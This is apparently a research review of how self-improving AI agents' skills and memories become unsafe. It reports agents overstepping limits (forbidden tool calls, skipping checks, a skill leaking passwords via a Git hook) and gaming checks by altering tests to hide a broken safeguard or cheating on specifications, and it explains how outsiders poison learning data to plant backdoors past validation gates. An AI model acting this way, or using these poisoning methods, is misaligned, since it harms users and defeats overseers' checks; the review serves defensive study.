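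Other experiments have changed agents' willingness to take unsafe actions or assist with harmful requests without teaching them anything about the task. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, requests for data they were not allowed to access. The system prompt encouraged tool use, told the agent to check authorization first, or did neither. These differences changed the share of runs with a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) showed eight open models the tools needed for AgentHarm's harmful requests but told them to answer in prose. Refusals fell in all eight, by 6 to 39 percentage points. This effect does not explain the skill study's result, because the agents in that study had the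 same tools in both conditions, but it shows that refusals can weaken before an agent learns any procedure.

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). In its experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B distilled strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair, then received requests for risky code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Before it had these strategies, the agent refused all but 0.6% of the requests, so greater ability alone could not explain the increase in successful attacks. Nearly all of it required the agent to refuse less. The experiment tested one model on one benchmark, and the strategies were notes in memory rather than skill files.

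Zhao and colleagues tried to identify the causes by having annotators read the cases in which adding experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some cases, the experience had mainly improved the agent's ability by fixing the format of its output. These made up at most 17% of cases for any model on BrowserART, and between 18% and 39% on SafeAgentBench. In the rest, the experience supplied either a general procedure or an action that was hazardous in the new setting, such as lighting a flame. The researchers conclude that experience biases agents toward acting. However, the labels describe what the experience contained, and a general procedure could make an agent either more able or more willing to act unsafely.

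Zhao and colleagues' final experiment gives better evidence that stored text affects refusals. When they added records of agents refusing harmful tasks, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. Adding records of agents carrying out harmful tasks made the agents less safe. Stored experience can therefore make an agent more or less likely to refuse, and a bank made only from successful harmless runs contains no examples of refusal.

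These results make it likely that weaker refusals explain part of the effect of skills and, in the coding agent's case, nearly all of the effect of memory. How much they contribute in the skill study is still unknown. AgentHarm, a benchmark designed by Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides most of the measurements needed to find out. It records how often an agent refuses, how well it performs when it does not refuse, and how well it handles a harmless version of the same task. One test could use only the harmful requests whose harmless versions an agent already completes reliably without a skill. A skill could do little to improve the agent's ability on these requests, so a rise in unsafe actions would suggest fewer refusals. A second test could compare the skill's procedure with text that only urges the agent to act.

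To count refusals, the researchers would have to check what the agent did as well as what it said. Cartagena and Teixeira found cases in all six models where the agent declined a request in its reply but made the forbidden tool calls.

If skills mainly make agents more capable, any useful refund skill will carry some of this risk, and the shop would need to control the payments themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a guard that checked each tool call before it ran greatly reduced unsafe actions. If skills mainly weaken refusals, stating in the skill when the agent should decline a refund might also help.

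### When a lesson loses its limits

Distilled skills may do more harm than the trajectories they came from because a summary can drop the circumstances that made an action appropriate. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in frontier models by giving agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and then later tasks that were not harmful requests. When an agent asked for confirmation during a chore, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions."

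In new sessions, the agents faced high-stakes tasks in which asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. Skipping a check takes no new ability, so the difference is in the agents' willingness to act without one.

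Liang and colleagues formalize the loss of limits. Suppose acting directly is right in context *c*₀ and wrong everywhere else. The full lesson is (act, *c*₀), but the note may keep only (act, ·), which applies in every context. An agent that follows the note exactly acts wrongly with probability *P*(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the chance that a new task *x* arises in some other context. For example, suppose the shop's agent learned to skip confirmation on refunds under $5 but saved only "skip confirmation". If 90% of refunds were $5 or more, it would wrongly skip confirmation on 90% of refunds.

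The raw transcripts of the same chores usually did less damage than the notes, which parallels the result for Qwen3-30B's source trajectories. The difference was greatest in a software repair experiment. Agents first updated outdated tests, which was the correct fix, and later met correct tests that had detected a broken safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 altered these tests so that they no longer detected the fault in 82% of runs with its own notes, 1% with transcripts and 3% with no memory. However, on tasks that applied a batch of decisions, transcripts did as much harm as notes for three of the five Claude models.

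The skills in Zhang and colleagues' study may have lost their limits in the same way, because the program removed specific details and the model that wrote the skills never saw the original request. The study did not test whether restoring this information would make the skills safer.

It is also unclear how far the results for skills extend to stronger models. Some frontier models already refuse most harmful requests. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 refused 94.3% of harmful agent tasks, and 95.5% when a short user biography and a mental health disclosure were added. But greater capability does not reliably protect a model. Liang and colleagues used a benchmark where agents can pass the tests only by violating the specification. Notes from legitimate test repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's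 only from 18% to 19%.

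## How an unsafe procedure passes from one task to later ones

An agent can also cause harm while handling a harmless request if an earlier task left an unsafe procedure in one of its skills. Suppose an angry customer persuades the shop's agent to refund $38.00 before it has looked up his order, then rates the conversation five stars. A program that learns from successful conversations might add "Refund upset customers immediately" to the refund skill. The agent may then send money to the next upset customer, even if she only wants to know where her parcel is.

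If an agent keeps nothing between sessions, an unsafe procedure ends with the conversation. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about deliberate attacks, whose effects last when an agent writes them into its memory or tools. Unplanned shortcuts also last when an agent saves them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check and saves the workaround as a general repair skill. The agent can then reuse the skill in later tasks without the record of the situation it came from.

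### The study that named misevolution

Shao and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" in 2025 for cases in which an agent's self-improvement leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. They studied the coding agent that stopped refusing risky requests, as well as agents that remember customer feedback, write their own tools or redesign their own workflows.

The feedback test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent records of past actions and the feedback those actions had received, followed by a new query. None of the seven models responded unsafely without the records, but with them an average of 72% of responses were unsafe. In one case, an agent offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot.

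A single success achieved by an unsafe procedure may be enough to make an agent unsafe in later tasks. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was a single simulation with an older model, but something similar could happen in the shop.

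The tool test used 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first wrote a tool to unpack an archive, then had to unpack another archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This total includes 34.5% of cases where the tool was flawed and 31% where the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

In the workflow test, optimizing only for coding performance produced a workflow that generated three answers and combined them. The refusal rate for risky coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most harmful one.

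Most newer models have the same weakness with remembered feedback. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 11 of them in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. In customer service, the records raised GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 0% to 100%, and nine other models reached at least 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields.

Warnings in the prompt helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references, not rules, unsafe responses fell from 72% to 51%. In Liu and colleagues' test, a safety prompt eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but left them at 100% in customer service. The problem also does not seem to fade with experience. Zhao and colleagues found that no model returned to its original level of safety as it kept learning from harmless tasks.

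### Writing, retrieving and following an unsafe skill

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) applies the idea to skills. In skill misevolution, an agent's learning method writes an unsafe procedure into a skill, and the agent retrieves the skill in a later task and causes harm by following it. Any of these steps may not happen. For example, the line about upset customers may sit in the shop's skill bank for months before a conversation leads the agent to retrieve it, and the agent may then ignore it.

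The formal condition uses three yes-or-no quantities for a skill bank *L* and a task *q*:

- Auth(*L*) is 1 if the bank contains an unsafe skill.
- Ret(*q*, *L*) is 1 if the agent retrieves an unsafe skill for the task.
- Harm(*q*, *L*) is 1 if the agent completes a harmful objective during the task.

Let *L*₀ be the bank before any learning and *L*₇ the bank at the end. Skill misevolution has occurred if Auth(*L*₇) = 1 and, for at least one new harmless task *q*,

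Ret(*q*, *L*₇) = 1 and Harm(*q*, *L*₇) > Harm(*q*, *L*₀)

The last comparison excludes harm that the agent would have caused without the learned skills.

SkillMisevo-Gym, a test environment built to observe each step, starts every task in a new container with a new conversation and afterwards deletes the files, processes and chat history. Only the skill bank carries over to the next task, so any lasting change in the agent's behavior must come from the bank.

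The tasks come from a companion benchmark, SkillMisevo-Bench, which has 525 tasks in 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. Each episode alternates blocks of three malicious tasks with blocks of three related harmless ones until the agent has done nine of each. The learning method updates the bank after every block. The episode ends with a "new session" of three harmless tasks, for which the agent receives only the final skill files. The imagined attacker writes the nine malicious tasks but cannot see or edit the bank.

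The episodes cover three ways in which a skill can go wrong:

- An ordinary label, such as "monitoring", becomes attached to an unsafe procedure (8 episodes).
- An automation keeps its general form but loses a limit on which data it may collect or where it may send them (8 episodes).
- A skill stores a whole chain of collecting, processing and sending data, although later tasks need only the local part (9 episodes).

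An automated attacker found these patterns by searching for malicious tasks that produced unsafe skills or made a related harmless task go wrong, and half of the learning tasks are malicious. The benchmark is therefore useful for studying how harm spreads and comparing methods, but its rates are not estimates of how often harm spreads in ordinary use.

### A Git hook that leaks passwords

Git, a program that tracks versions of code, can automatically run scripts called hooks at set moments. In one episode, a user asks Claude Code for a hook that runs whenever a developer checks out a version of the code. The hook would read local environment and configuration files and send them to "the team's endpoint". Environment files often contain passwords and access keys. The user also asks the agent to save the hook as the standard convention.

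The agent complies whether or not it can learn. With a learning method called AutoSkill, however, the procedure becomes a skill named `git-post-checkout-config-sync-hook`.

In the new session, a user asks for the standard Git hooks for a fresh copy of a project, including the "house config-sync". Without saved skills, the agent writes a script that copies local templates and sends no data out. With AutoSkill, it retrieves the saved skill and writes a hook that posts the contents of the environment file to the outside address. Both versions complete the requested work, so a usefulness score would not show the difference.

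The later user asks for a house convention, and the bank holds the only description of one. A good employee might follow it too. The mistake happened earlier, when AutoSkill turned one user's instruction into a convention for everyone. A human reviewer might not have caught it, because the model that rated the skills gave this one 5 out of 5 for unsafe content but also 4 out of 5 for how legitimate the unsafe step looked.

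### Which methods carried harm forward

Mao and colleagues tested five learning methods in four agent harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), plus a method built into Hermes. All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session, and 15 caused harm there (14 according to a second judge model). Every combination used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results for Claude Code and Codex are weak evidence about Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models. MiniMax-M2.7 completed between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks even without learning, so the methods had many unsafe runs to learn from.

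| Method | What it learns from | Harm in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill | Runs that missed the task's objective | 25.3% to 30.7% |
| AutoSkill | All runs | 14.7% to 29.3% |
| SkillsVote | Runs that met the task's objective | 18.7% in Claude Code, 2.7% in OpenClaw |
| SkillClaw | All runs | 0% in Claude Code, 1.3% in OpenClaw |
| SkillOpt | Failures suggest edits, and successful tasks test them | 0% in all four |

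EvoSkill passed harmful behavior on to later tasks in every harness. It revises skills after failed runs, and the setup counted a run on a malicious task as failed if the agent did not complete the harmful objective. EvoSkill therefore treated refusals as failures to fix. In OpenClaw, it raised the share of malicious tasks that the agent completed from 44.0% to 75.6%. SkillsVote saves successes instead, but it has a similar problem because completing the harmful objective counted as a success.

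SkillClaw's low rates are limited evidence of safety. In Hermes, its agent completed only 11.6% of the harmless learning tasks, so it had few chances to do harm along the way.

Learning made agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. Of the 15 combinations that caused harm in the new session, 12 also completed more of that session's tasks than the same harness did without learning. A shop that chose a method by how many customers the method served well could easily pick one that also spreads unsafe procedures.

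The evidence on where an unsafe procedure stops being passed on is weaker than the evidence on harm itself. With EvoSkill in Codex, harm occurred in at least 19 of the 75 new-session tasks, but the agent retrieved an unsafe skill in only 10. At least nine harmful results therefore have no recorded cause. The harness may have supplied a skill without logging it, or the rating model may have classed a dangerous skill as safe. Chance is unlikely to explain these results, because agents without learned skills caused almost no harm on the same tasks.

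### Did SkillOpt's gate prevent the harm?

SkillOpt wrote unsafe skills in all four harnesses, but the main judge found no later harm in any of them. The second judge found harm in one of Claude Code's 75 tasks (1.33%). That could be an error, because the second judge also flagged about 6% of harmless runs as harmful in a sample labeled by people, although that sample deliberately included borderline cases. Finding no harm in 75 tasks is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

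In this experiment, SkillOpt's validation gate scored malicious tasks by whether the agent completed the harmful objective, so an edit could pass because it made the agent better at stealing data. In Hermes, SkillOpt raised the share of malicious tasks completed from 43.6% to 66.2%.

The gate could still have blocked unsafe edits by accident. It tested candidate skills on tasks that the agent had just completed, when there were any, and required a strictly higher score than the current skill's. If the current skill succeeded on all of those tasks again, no candidate could score higher, and the gate would reject every edit, safe or unsafe. Mao and colleagues do not report how many edits the gate accepted, so this is a guess.

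A lack of retrieval is consistent with the results in OpenClaw, where SkillOpt's unsafe skills were very general but agents retrieved none of them in new-session tasks. It is not consistent with the results in the other three harnesses. In Codex, agents retrieved an unsafe SkillOpt skill in 12% of new-session tasks but caused no harm.

Even the OpenClaw result is puzzling. The paper says SkillOpt adds its single document to every later task without a search. Yet in one OpenClaw episode, the only document SkillOpt wrote was unsafe, and the log shows no unsafe retrieval in any of the three final tasks. Neither explanation is therefore established. Running SkillOpt without its gate, and separately forcing agents to read the unsafe text, would help settle the question.

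### How much exposure it takes

Later harm depended on the malicious tasks, not on learning itself. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious blocks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, and the agents remained about as useful. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that harmless skills increase unsafe actions, because Zhang's team tested harmful requests, whereas the new session contained only harmless ones.

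A separate test varied the number of malicious tasks for two combinations. The table gives the rate of harm in the new session.

| Malicious tasks so far | Claude Code with AutoSkill | Hermes with its built-in method | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 6 | 30.7% | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| 9 | 34.7% | 48.0% | 41.3% |

Most of the increase came with the first three malicious tasks. But the first row is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% from the harmless-only test. The choice of combinations explains a little of the gap, since these two averaged 4.0% in that test, but 12 points remain unexplained. The agents in the first row had not learned anything, so they should have behaved like the agents without learning, which caused almost no harm.

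The results after nine malicious tasks have a similar problem. Claude Code with AutoSkill reached 34.7% here, but only 16.0% in the main comparison, which used the same schedule. The paper explains neither gap. Some difference in how the researchers ran or scored this test seems to have raised its rates throughout, so the absolute levels are unreliable. The rise from zero to three tasks is better evidence, because it appears within the same test for both combinations.

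Agents did harm in 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks when the malicious tasks came first, compared with 19.8% when they came last, but harm in the new session was similar either way. If an unsafe procedure enters the bank late, the bank may seem safe during learning because few tasks have used the procedure yet. Mixing harmless and malicious runs in the same update did not reliably reduce harm.

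### SafeEvolve and its price

Mao and colleagues' defense, SafeEvolve, wraps around an existing learning method and acts both when the method writes a skill and when an agent reuses it.

When the method proposes a skill, a critic model reads it together with its history. The critic returns a risk score between 0 and 1 and marks the unsafe passages. A second model, the deleter, removes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. SafeEvolve keeps the repaired version if it still loads and the critic rates it less risky. If two attempts fail, SafeEvolve adds the original skill to the bank with the critic's findings attached.

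During later tasks, SafeEvolve ranks skills by their estimated usefulness and their risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve counts the harm against every skill the agent retrieved. It retires a skill after two harmful results or once the skill's risk reaches 0.6. A shop could use this part of SafeEvolve only if it could detect that a conversation had ended in harm.

The deleter is not allowed to add text, so it could remove "Refund upset customers immediately" from the refund skill but could not restore a confirmation step that an earlier edit had deleted.

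The researchers compared defenses in OpenClaw and averaged the results for AutoSkill and EvoSkill. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security add-ons for OpenClaw. The usefulness-only control manages the bank as SafeEvolve does, but it receives no safety information and makes no repairs.

| Defense | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm in the new session | New-session tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
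| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness-only control | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut later harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of the new session's tasks that agents completed also fell by 12.7 points. During learning, usefulness had fallen by only 0.4 points. SafeEvolve reduced later harm much more than it reduced how often agents completed malicious tasks in the first place, which fell only from 70.4% to 66.0%.

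The variant SafeEvolve-UP is designed to keep the useful parts of a skill. The deleter must preserve the harmless workflow, and a repaired skill must pass a replay on a few harmless tasks before it replaces the original. If the repaired skill fails, SafeEvolve-UP can put the original in a reversible quarantine. The variant recovered 11.3 of the 12.7 lost points, but its reduction in harm was 1.3 points smaller.

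SecureClaw caused less harm than SafeEvolve-UP and completed more tasks. SafeEvolve caused harm in one fewer task than SecureClaw, out of 150. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is a cleaner bank with far fewer unsafe retrievals, which could matter more over runs longer than three tasks.

The control's average combines two different results. Without any safety information, the control cut EvoSkill's later harm from 28.0% to zero but left AutoSkill's about the same (14.7% before, 16.0% after). Pruning skills that don't help can remove unsafe ones by chance, but it doesn't protect against a skill that is both useful and unsafe, like the Git hook.

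The researchers also removed SafeEvolve's parts one at a time:

- Without the deleter, later harm rose from 4.0% to 7.3%. All of the increase came from AutoSkill.
- Without the record of which skills preceded harm, new-session harm stayed at 4.0%, but harm on harmless tasks during learning rose from 4.4% to 8.2%.
- Without retirement, unsafe retrieval doubled to 17.3% and later harm rose to 5.3%, while completed tasks rose from 40.7% to 60.7%.

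Retirement therefore seems to account for most of the drop in task completion. SafeEvolve without retirement caused as much harm as SafeEvolve-UP, but its completion rate was 8.7 percentage points higher. The samples are small, and the unsafe skills that stay in the bank might cause harm later, but developers should test this simpler version before adopting SafeEvolve-UP.

Other safeguards on learning have a similar drawback. In experiments in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the share of harmful updates that agents saved from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of available improvements that agents missed from 0% to 16.5%.

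### The other SafeEvolve

In September 2026, a different team published an unrelated method under the same name, *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It uses an agent's past runs to make the agent safer, instead of filtering what another method has learned. It revises the agent's safety prompt and skill bank, then trains the model's weights to make better use of them.

The method changes one component at a time and tests the old and new versions on the same tasks. If *J* is the average score, it accepts a new version *H′* in place of *H* only if

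*J*(*H′*) ≥ *J*(*H*) + δ

and safety, performance on harmless tasks and the quality of tool use have not become worse. The score itself depends on the task. Harmless tasks count completed work, harmful requests count harm avoided, and tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions count both. SkillOpt's rule has no such safety condition.

The table gives the results for the small model Qwen3.5-4B on AgentHarm, the benchmark of malicious multi-step tasks.

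| Version | Harm score | Harmful requests refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 29.0% | 83.1 |
| With evolved skills | 16.8 | 77.0% | 77.5 |
| With evolved skills and trained weights | 12.3 | 83.8% | 71.3 |

The skills alone achieved about 90% of the reduction in harm, so a skill optimizer can make an agent much safer when the score it optimizes includes safety. Training the weights added a smaller gain and doubled the loss on harmless tasks. Training mattered more for a second small model, Qwen3-4B. Skills raised its refusal rate only from 7.4% to 22.9%, and training then raised it to 71.9%, while the model's score on harmless tasks improved.

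Mao, Qu and colleagues did not test whether their skill bank could pick up an unsafe procedure and pass it on to later harmless tasks. Their acceptance rule should help prevent this, but only if the tasks it is based on expose the harm. If none of the test tasks asks for a Git hook, the rule could still accept the password-leaking hook.

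## Tampering with a skill or with what it learns from

The password-leaking hook entered the skill bank because a user asked the agent to save it. An outsider can try for the same result without touching the skill file. Suppose the shop downloads its refund skill from a public marketplace, lets an optimizer improve it from customer conversations, and scores the revisions on practice cases from a supplier. The file's author could hide a harmful instruction in it, a customer could stage conversations for the optimizer to learn from, and the supplier could include wrong answers in the practice cases. Inspecting the downloaded file would not protect the shop against the last two attacks.

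### Flawed and malicious files in public registries

A downloaded skill can do harm through its text, which the agent reads as instructions, or through its scripts, which normally run with all the user's permissions. Two studies estimated how common harmful skills are, and their figures differ by a factor of about 160.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces. They removed duplicates, near-empty files and non-English skills, scanned the remaining 31,132, and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. That figure combines malicious code, careless code and risky patterns, such as access to more files than the skill needs, because the scanner cannot reliably tell them apart. On a labeled sample, 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole set,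 the true share is 0.261 × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted only deliberate abuse. They ran an automatic scan on 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces, which flagged 4,287 as suspicious. They then ran the flagged skills in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys, and saw suspicious behavior in 762 cases. After reviewing the code and logs, they confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. One actor had published more than half of the malicious skills. The marketplaces removed all 157.

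The 26.1% is therefore an estimate of how many skills deserve a security review, while the 0.16% is the share that researchers showed to be attacks. The true share of malicious skills could be higher, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that passed the scan. But suspicious-looking code is weak evidence of intent. In the earlier study, 5.2% of skills had patterns rated as strong signs of malice, more than 30 times the confirmed rate.

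Other counts vary with the registry and the method. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 from seven registries. Of these, 262 were previously unknown and came from three registries that claim to run security checks. On ClawHub, the largest public registry, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, including copies that publishers re-uploaded under new names. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found 703 from only 50 ClawHub accounts, partly by recovering deleted files. These counts don't measure a shop's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on which skills people download.

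A flaw that an honest author leaves in a skill matters only if an attacker can reach it. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scanned all 48,682 skills on ClawHub for such flaws. The scanner flagged 848 skills whose own code might let the agent's input run as a command, and reviewers confirmed 315. Another 1,555 skills relied on software packages with known vulnerabilities, but the agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of them. In a live test with an old model, GPT-4o-mini, instructions planted in outside content made the agent run an attacker's command with 48.5% of 200 flagged skills. The command went through a flaw in the skill itself with only 5.0% of the 200. In nearly all the other successful attacks, the command ran in the agent's own command shell before the skill started, so repairing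 the skills would not have stopped them.

Users cannot count on the agent to notice a malicious file. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, gave two coding agents 2,826 skills that presented a harmful command as routine setup. Gemini CLI complied with the command in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. The agents explicitly recognized a danger in only 2% of all runs. Qwen Code's compliance rate is less certain because the three judge models agreed on its runs no better than chance.

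### How a trusted optimizer learns an outsider's rule

The shop could avoid marketplaces and let its own optimizer write every skill from its own agent's runs. The optimizer finds actions that recur in successful runs and turns them into general instructions. It usually has no information about who caused an action to recur, or why. If an outsider can make a harmful action appear in several runs that end well, the optimizer may write that action into the skill, even if nobody has tampered with the optimizer itself.

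Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, identify three conditions for this process to succeed. The outsider's records must pass any filters, the learning system must attribute the outcome to the harmful action, and the action must remain in the finished text. The outsider in their study can read the current skill and contribute complete run records, but cannot see other people's records or edit the skill. When 3 of 30 records came from the outsider, the harmful behavior entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials with SkillClaw, a system that learns from many users' sessions. With Trace2Skill, which analyzes successes and failures separately, it entered in 369 of 600.

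Repeating the planted record made the attack much more likely to succeed. In a smaller test, one planted record among 30 succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two succeeded in 21, and three succeeded in all 25. Three among 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25. A trial counted as a success if harmful text ended up in a skill. No agent acted on that text, so the rates don't measure actual harm. The researchers had also switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks.

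*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) studies an outsider with much less access, who can only submit tasks and read the replies, as any customer could. The shop's own agent therefore produces every record. The outsider tries to plant a backdoor, a rule that changes the agent's behavior only when a task contains a certain marker. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed a marked task correctly and also carried out the outsider's extra action. The average success rate was 45.6% with SkillOpt and 51.1% with Trace2Skill, close to the 51.7% achieved by writing the rule directly into a finished skill.

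Those rates understate how reliably the agent followed the rule, because it completed only about half of the marked tasks correctly and added the extra action in at least nine out of ten of those. The pattern appeared in half of the 40 runs that each system learned from, which is a lot for a single customer, but with SkillOpt the success rate was still 39.4% when only 5 of the 40 runs contained it. Up to five later rounds of harmless learning did not remove the rule.

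In *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the outsider chooses which runs the system learns from and attaches notes on why they worked. Every run is a genuine success that has passed verification. The resulting skill applies an action that was right in those runs to cases where it is wrong, much as the notes in Liang and colleagues' study lost the limits on when they applied. On a test of logical inference, the agent's accuracy fell from 94% to 24%. Without the attached notes it was 96%, but on a coding test leaving out the notes made almost no difference. These results suggest that a learning system should ignore explanations supplied by contributors, though this may not always help.

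High success rates in one experiment may not carry over to another. When Zhang and colleagues tried two earlier methods, including Chen and colleagues', on two learning systems, only 3 of 36 trials put the complete behavior into a skill. The systems rejected 24 as unsafe and kept only part of the behavior in the other 9. But an outsider who can first practice on a copy of the learning system may do much better. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an outsider who then contributed tasks with reference answers. Across four systems and three benchmarks, the marked tasks triggered the chosen behavior 79.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about one point. Luo and colleagues' fixed method averaged 37.6% in the same comparison. An optimizer's resistance to a published attack therefore gives little assurance that it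 will resist an attack adapted to that optimizer.

### Wrong answers in the scoring data

An outsider can also influence a skill through the reference answers that score it. In the mislabeled contracts that Wahi described, an accidental error led an optimizer to delete correct tax rules. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, studied deliberate errors in SkillOpt. Their outsider contributes practice tasks, some of which contain a marker and a wrong reference answer, but cannot change the models, the optimizer or the skill. To create a lasting backdoor, the rule has to get through each of these steps:

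1. The editing model notices the link between the marker and the answer, and writes it down as an exact rule.
2. The rule survives when SkillOpt merges the proposed edits and cuts them to the edit budget.
3. The candidate skill that contains the rule beats the current skill at the validation gate.
4. Later edits leave the rule in place.
5. The agent follows the rule on new tasks.

In a question-answering test, 30% of the 400 training answers were wrong and all the validation answers were correct. The rule passed every step in all three runs. Each finished skill gave the outsider's answer to all 200 marked test questions and to none of the 200 ordinary ones. In the one run with a clean comparison, the tampered skill answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly and the clean skill answered 171, so a normal accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

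In two of the three runs, the rule ended up in the protected slow-update section, which is meant to preserve long-term lessons but can also preserve a backdoor. Zhou and colleagues found that the released code fills this section without a validation check.

The attack failed on spreadsheet editing, where no finished skill kept an exact rule. SkillOpt instructs the editing model to generalize and avoid task-specific values, so the model left out the details that the backdoor needed. When the researchers relaxed that instruction, the edit budget still removed the rule in two of three runs. In the third, SkillOpt had too few edits to need ranking, and the rule persisted. Koh and colleagues caution that neither obstacle was designed as a defense. Luo and colleagues' method also failed here, with no successes in 120 marked tasks, although they had reported success rates of 32% to 62% for SkillOpt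 on the same benchmark with other models.

Wrong training answers change what the editing model tries to fix, while wrong validation answers change which candidate is selected. To separate these effects, the researchers used 100 training tasks with 10 wrong answers and varied the number of wrong answers among 100 validation tasks. When all the validation answers were correct, SkillOpt repeatedly wrote the rule but never kept it. It kept the rule when 5, 10 or 20 were wrong. Each setting was run only once, so the results show that wrong validation answers can help a backdoor but don't establish how many are needed.

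Wrong validation answers can even make the gate choose a worse skill. In the run with 10 wrong answers, the winning candidate scored 77 out of 100 and the current skill scored 70. The candidate matched all 10 wrong answers and solved 67 of the other 90 tasks. If the current skill matched none of the wrong answers, it solved 70 of those 90 tasks, three more than its replacement.

### How a useful edit carries a harmful one

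Correct validation answers did not stop the backdoor in the three-run test, because a gate can accept a harmful rule that does nothing for the score. Let *S* be the current skill, *b* the backdoor rule and *c* a useful edit. If the marker never appears in the validation tasks, the rule never takes effect there, and apart from noise

*R*(*S* + *b* + *c*) = *R*(*S* + *c*)

SkillOpt accepts or rejects a candidate's edits together, so if *c* raises the score, *b* enters the skill too. The deletion of the refund skill's confirmation step was accepted in the same way, alongside a useful formatting rule.

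Koh and colleagues measured this effect on 40 questions that the starting skill answered inconsistently. They reworded the backdoor rule so that it would not affect ordinary answers and scored each version ten times against a fixed threshold.

| Text added to the skill | Average score | Passed the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 |
| Backdoor rule | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 |
| Useful edit | 0.3725 | 10 of 10 |
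| Both | 0.3775 | 10 of 10 |

Adding the backdoor rule to the useful edit changed the score by 0.005, a fifth of one question. Adding the useful edit to the backdoor rule raised the score by about 0.21, more than eight questions. The researchers picked these questions to make the effect visible. Useful edits from an actual optimization step had a smaller effect, raising the backdoor's pass rate from 5 in 10 to 9 in 10.

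### Defenses and what they miss

A digital signature can prove that the shop's optimizer wrote a skill, but not that the runs behind it were free of manipulation. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend recording which runs and contributors supported each change, along with any evidence against it. They also tested a gate that accepts a new behavior only if at least three users in separate groups support it. No group may supply most of the support, and the supporting records must share little wording. The gate blocked all 25 skill updates that relied on a single group's records.

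With no misses in 25 trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 11%. The test also relied on the system already having information about which users belonged together, and an outsider with several convincing accounts might get past the gate. Only one legitimate update was tested, and it passed, so how often the gate blocks useful lessons is unknown. It could, for example, block a valuable correction that a shop learned from only one customer's case.

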